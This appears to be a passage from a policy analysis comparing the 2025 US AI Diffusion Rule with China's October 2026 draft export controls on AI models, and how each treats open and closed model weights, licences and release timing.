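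Sending such weights abroad generally required a licence. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) made an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries. They could also keep the weights in most other countries, though not in China, if the site met security standards. For example, a French company could have run an American closed model in its own secure data centre in Brazil, but a Brazilian company would have needed a licence to do the same.

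The rule also covered weights made outside the United States. If a foreign developer trained a closed model above the threshold on controlled American chips, American export law applied to the weights and to any fine-tuned or compressed version.

The controls exempted published weights, regardless of the model's size. American export law has long excluded information that anyone can obtain, because foreign buyers can get it without an exporter's help. BIS also judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks for the time being. The largest published models were still below the threshold, and Meta had trained its biggest Llama 3.1 model with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

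BIS also tied the threshold to published models. A closed model needed no licence if it was less powerful than the best published one, since foreigners could already download something better. For example, if a company had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, other companies could have exported a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ without a licence.

However, training operations are an imperfect measure of ability. By the rule of thumb used earlier, Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, so it probably took fewer. Yet it matched the best closed models from about three months earlier. Under the export rule, K3's release would not have lifted the controls on any of those models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

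BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025, 120 days after publication, to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it called burdensome for American companies and harmful to relations with countries outside the favoured group. No developer had to obtain a licence under 4E091, so the rule provides no evidence of how such a control works in practice.

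### China's draft of October 2026

China has kept a catalogue of controlled technologies since 2001. The commerce ministry explained in 2025 that companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence for restricted ones. For everything else, they only have to register the contract.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export controls (商务部, 2026). The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Technology already in the public domain, for example through open-source release or academic papers, is exempt.

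The prohibited entries include technology for generating malicious code. They also include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times.

The tests for restricted models are broader. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, reports that a model is restricted if it meets any one of three tests: at least 10²⁶ training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 meet the second test. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but meets the third, according to 荣. The third test depends on whose ranking officials use, and a model can drop out of the top ten when a competitor releases a better one.

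The ministry said the revision was routine, did not target any country, and was meant to keep dangerous technology from people who might attack critical systems. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the revision as part of China's competition with Washington. 荣 also connects it to Manus, a Chinese maker of AI agents that moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026.

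The ministry's spokesperson said that the test for models is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export, but providing access through an API, app or website does not, nor does providing a lightweight version that runs on a user's own device. Some exports of restricted technology would receive automatic licences, including open-source releases and deployment on a company's own cloud abroad. In most of these cases, the spokesperson said, companies could export as soon as they had filed.

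Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, and must do so until the final catalogue takes effect. A company must register when it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses one for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and in other cases the ministry specifies. The exporter has to judge whether its technology is on the list. The announcement does not mention a waiting period or an approval step.

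The public comment period closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December. For the previous revision, the ministry published a draft on 2 January 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, and the final version more than six months later, on 15 July.

### Three exports under the Chinese draft

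Suppose a developer in Hangzhou wants to upload new weights to Hugging Face, an American site. A model with 30 billion parameters and ordinary abilities is probably not restricted. A model with 2.5 trillion parameters is restricted, and the exemption for public technology does not apply because the weights are not public until they are uploaded. The developer therefore needs a licence but should get one automatically. Once the weights are uploaded, they are public and the draft no longer restricts copying them.

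The meaning of "open source" is less clear, because neither the announcement nor the spokesperson's answers define it. 荣 assumes that it includes K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, although both licences require some companies to get permission. A developer could publish first on ModelScope, Alibaba's download site, and argue that the later upload to Hugging Face only copies something already public. The hardest case is a model that is very good at hacking. Officials might class it as restricted technology for finding software flaws, or as prohibited technology for generating malicious code, which cannot get an export licence.

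The interim registration requirement is also hard to apply to open releases, because it covers the recipient and the destination country, and anyone anywhere can download public weights. Officials still appear to want such releases registered. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster and cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

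If the developer keeps the 2.5-trillion-parameter model closed and sends the weights to an American cloud company under a private contract, it is exporting restricted technology to someone else's servers. It therefore needs an ordinary licence and, in the meantime, registration. It would need neither if it had already published the same weights.

That distinction could affect agreements like Moonshot's with DigitalOcean, which includes early access to the next model. If early access means receiving the weights before publication, it would require a licence even when the public release a week later gets one automatically. Seven companies offered K3 on the day Moonshot published it, so some hosts probably receive weights early. Those hosts might have to launch future models later.

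The draft is also unclear about rented servers. A developer that rents machines in Virginia and keeps sole control of the weights has not given them to anyone else, but the machines are not its "own cloud". The spokesperson extended automatic licences to similar situations where the risk is manageable, but did not say whether renting qualifies.

The draft does not apply to API access sold from servers in China, even if the model is restricted, because the foreign customer only sends and receives text and the weights stay in China. If the developer moves the model to Singapore to give faster answers, the API sales remain outside the draft, but moving the weights is an export. A customer who fine-tunes a model through the API has received only a service if the tuned model stays in China, but has probably received restricted technology if they download the tuned weights.

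### Why published weights get easier treatment

The table compares how the two governments treated models above their thresholds.

| | US rule, 2025 | Chinese draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already public | Exempt | Exempt |
| New open release | Exempt | Automatic licence |
| Developer's own servers abroad | No licence needed in most countries if secure | Automatic licence |
| Private delivery to a foreign company | Licence, with exceptions for allied countries' companies | Licence |
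| API access | Not covered | Not covered |

Both governments could expect a private transfer of weights to be easier to control than a public release. It has a known sender and recipient, and the weights are still secret, so refusing a licence can keep them from the buyer. Once weights are public, refusing one exporter a licence doesn't stop the buyer from downloading them elsewhere.

Both governments also wanted foreigners to use their countries' models. Downloadable weights are a large part of the Chinese models' appeal, and the Chinese ministry said it meant to encourage open source. Before the draft appeared, AI companies had reportedly warned regulators that strict controls would slow the adoption of Chinese models abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

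The objection to exempting published weights is that publication reaches more people than any private sale. Under the American rule, a developer needed a licence to send closed weights to one careful hospital in Brazil, but could have published the same weights without one, making them available even to foreign armies and criminals. If the aim is to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, this is backwards. The objection has become stronger as open models such as Zhipu's have become better at hacking.

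The American approach makes more sense if the aim is to protect a lead. Closed models are usually ahead of open ones, so controlling them keeps the best weights from rivals until open models catch up, which now takes only months. China's draft goes somewhat further because the government would learn about a powerful model before release, even if the licence were automatic. It could use that notice to intervene, though the ministry has not said that it would.

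### Has the licence requirement slowed open releases?

An ordinary licence could seriously delay a release. Under China's technology-export regulations, the ministry has 30 working days to decide on an application. The exporter can negotiate the contract in substance only after the ministry approves, and the ministry then has another 15 working days to review the signed contract. Together the two reviews can take nine weeks, which would have put K3 158 days behind the best closed models at its release, instead of 95.

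Automatic licences should avoid most of this delay for open releases if the ministry grants them as quickly as it says it will. Developers would still have to decide whether a model is restricted and whether its training data is too sensitive. Some might design a model with 1.9 trillion parameters to stay below the limit, though they would need a licence if it ranked in the top ten.

A delay can also benefit the developer. Moonshot was the only seller of K3.1 Pro for twelve days. A nine-week wait would have made that period five times as long, while customers waited for cheaper hosts.

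So far there is little sign of delay. Officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to advanced models since June 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, with options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China. Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu still published large models in July and August. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within six days of the announcement.

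K3.1 Pro is the best test since then, because it has 2.8 trillion parameters and came out a week after the draft. The wait for its weights was only one day longer than for K3's. This suggests that registration did not delay Moonshot, although K3.1 Pro is only one model and was released under the interim rules, not the licence requirement itself.

Zhipu published the GLM-5.3 weights in August, well before the draft, so the release covered in EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) is not a second example.

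The uncertainty may discourage companies from relying on Chinese models even if every release goes ahead. Gradient Flow advised companies in July to stop assuming that future Chinese models would arrive promptly with downloadable weights, and to keep a backup supplier. A company that follows this advice has less reason to build a product around Qwen or Kimi.

Alibaba's decision not to publish the weights of Qwen4-Max is harder to interpret. The draft may have influenced the decision, since the model's 2.4 trillion parameters put it above the draft's limit and Alibaba launched it the day after the comment period closed. But Alibaba has published the weights of only one Max model, so it may just have returned to its usual practice of withholding them. Its reported plan to publish smaller Qwen4 models fits either explanation, since those would probably fall below the limit.
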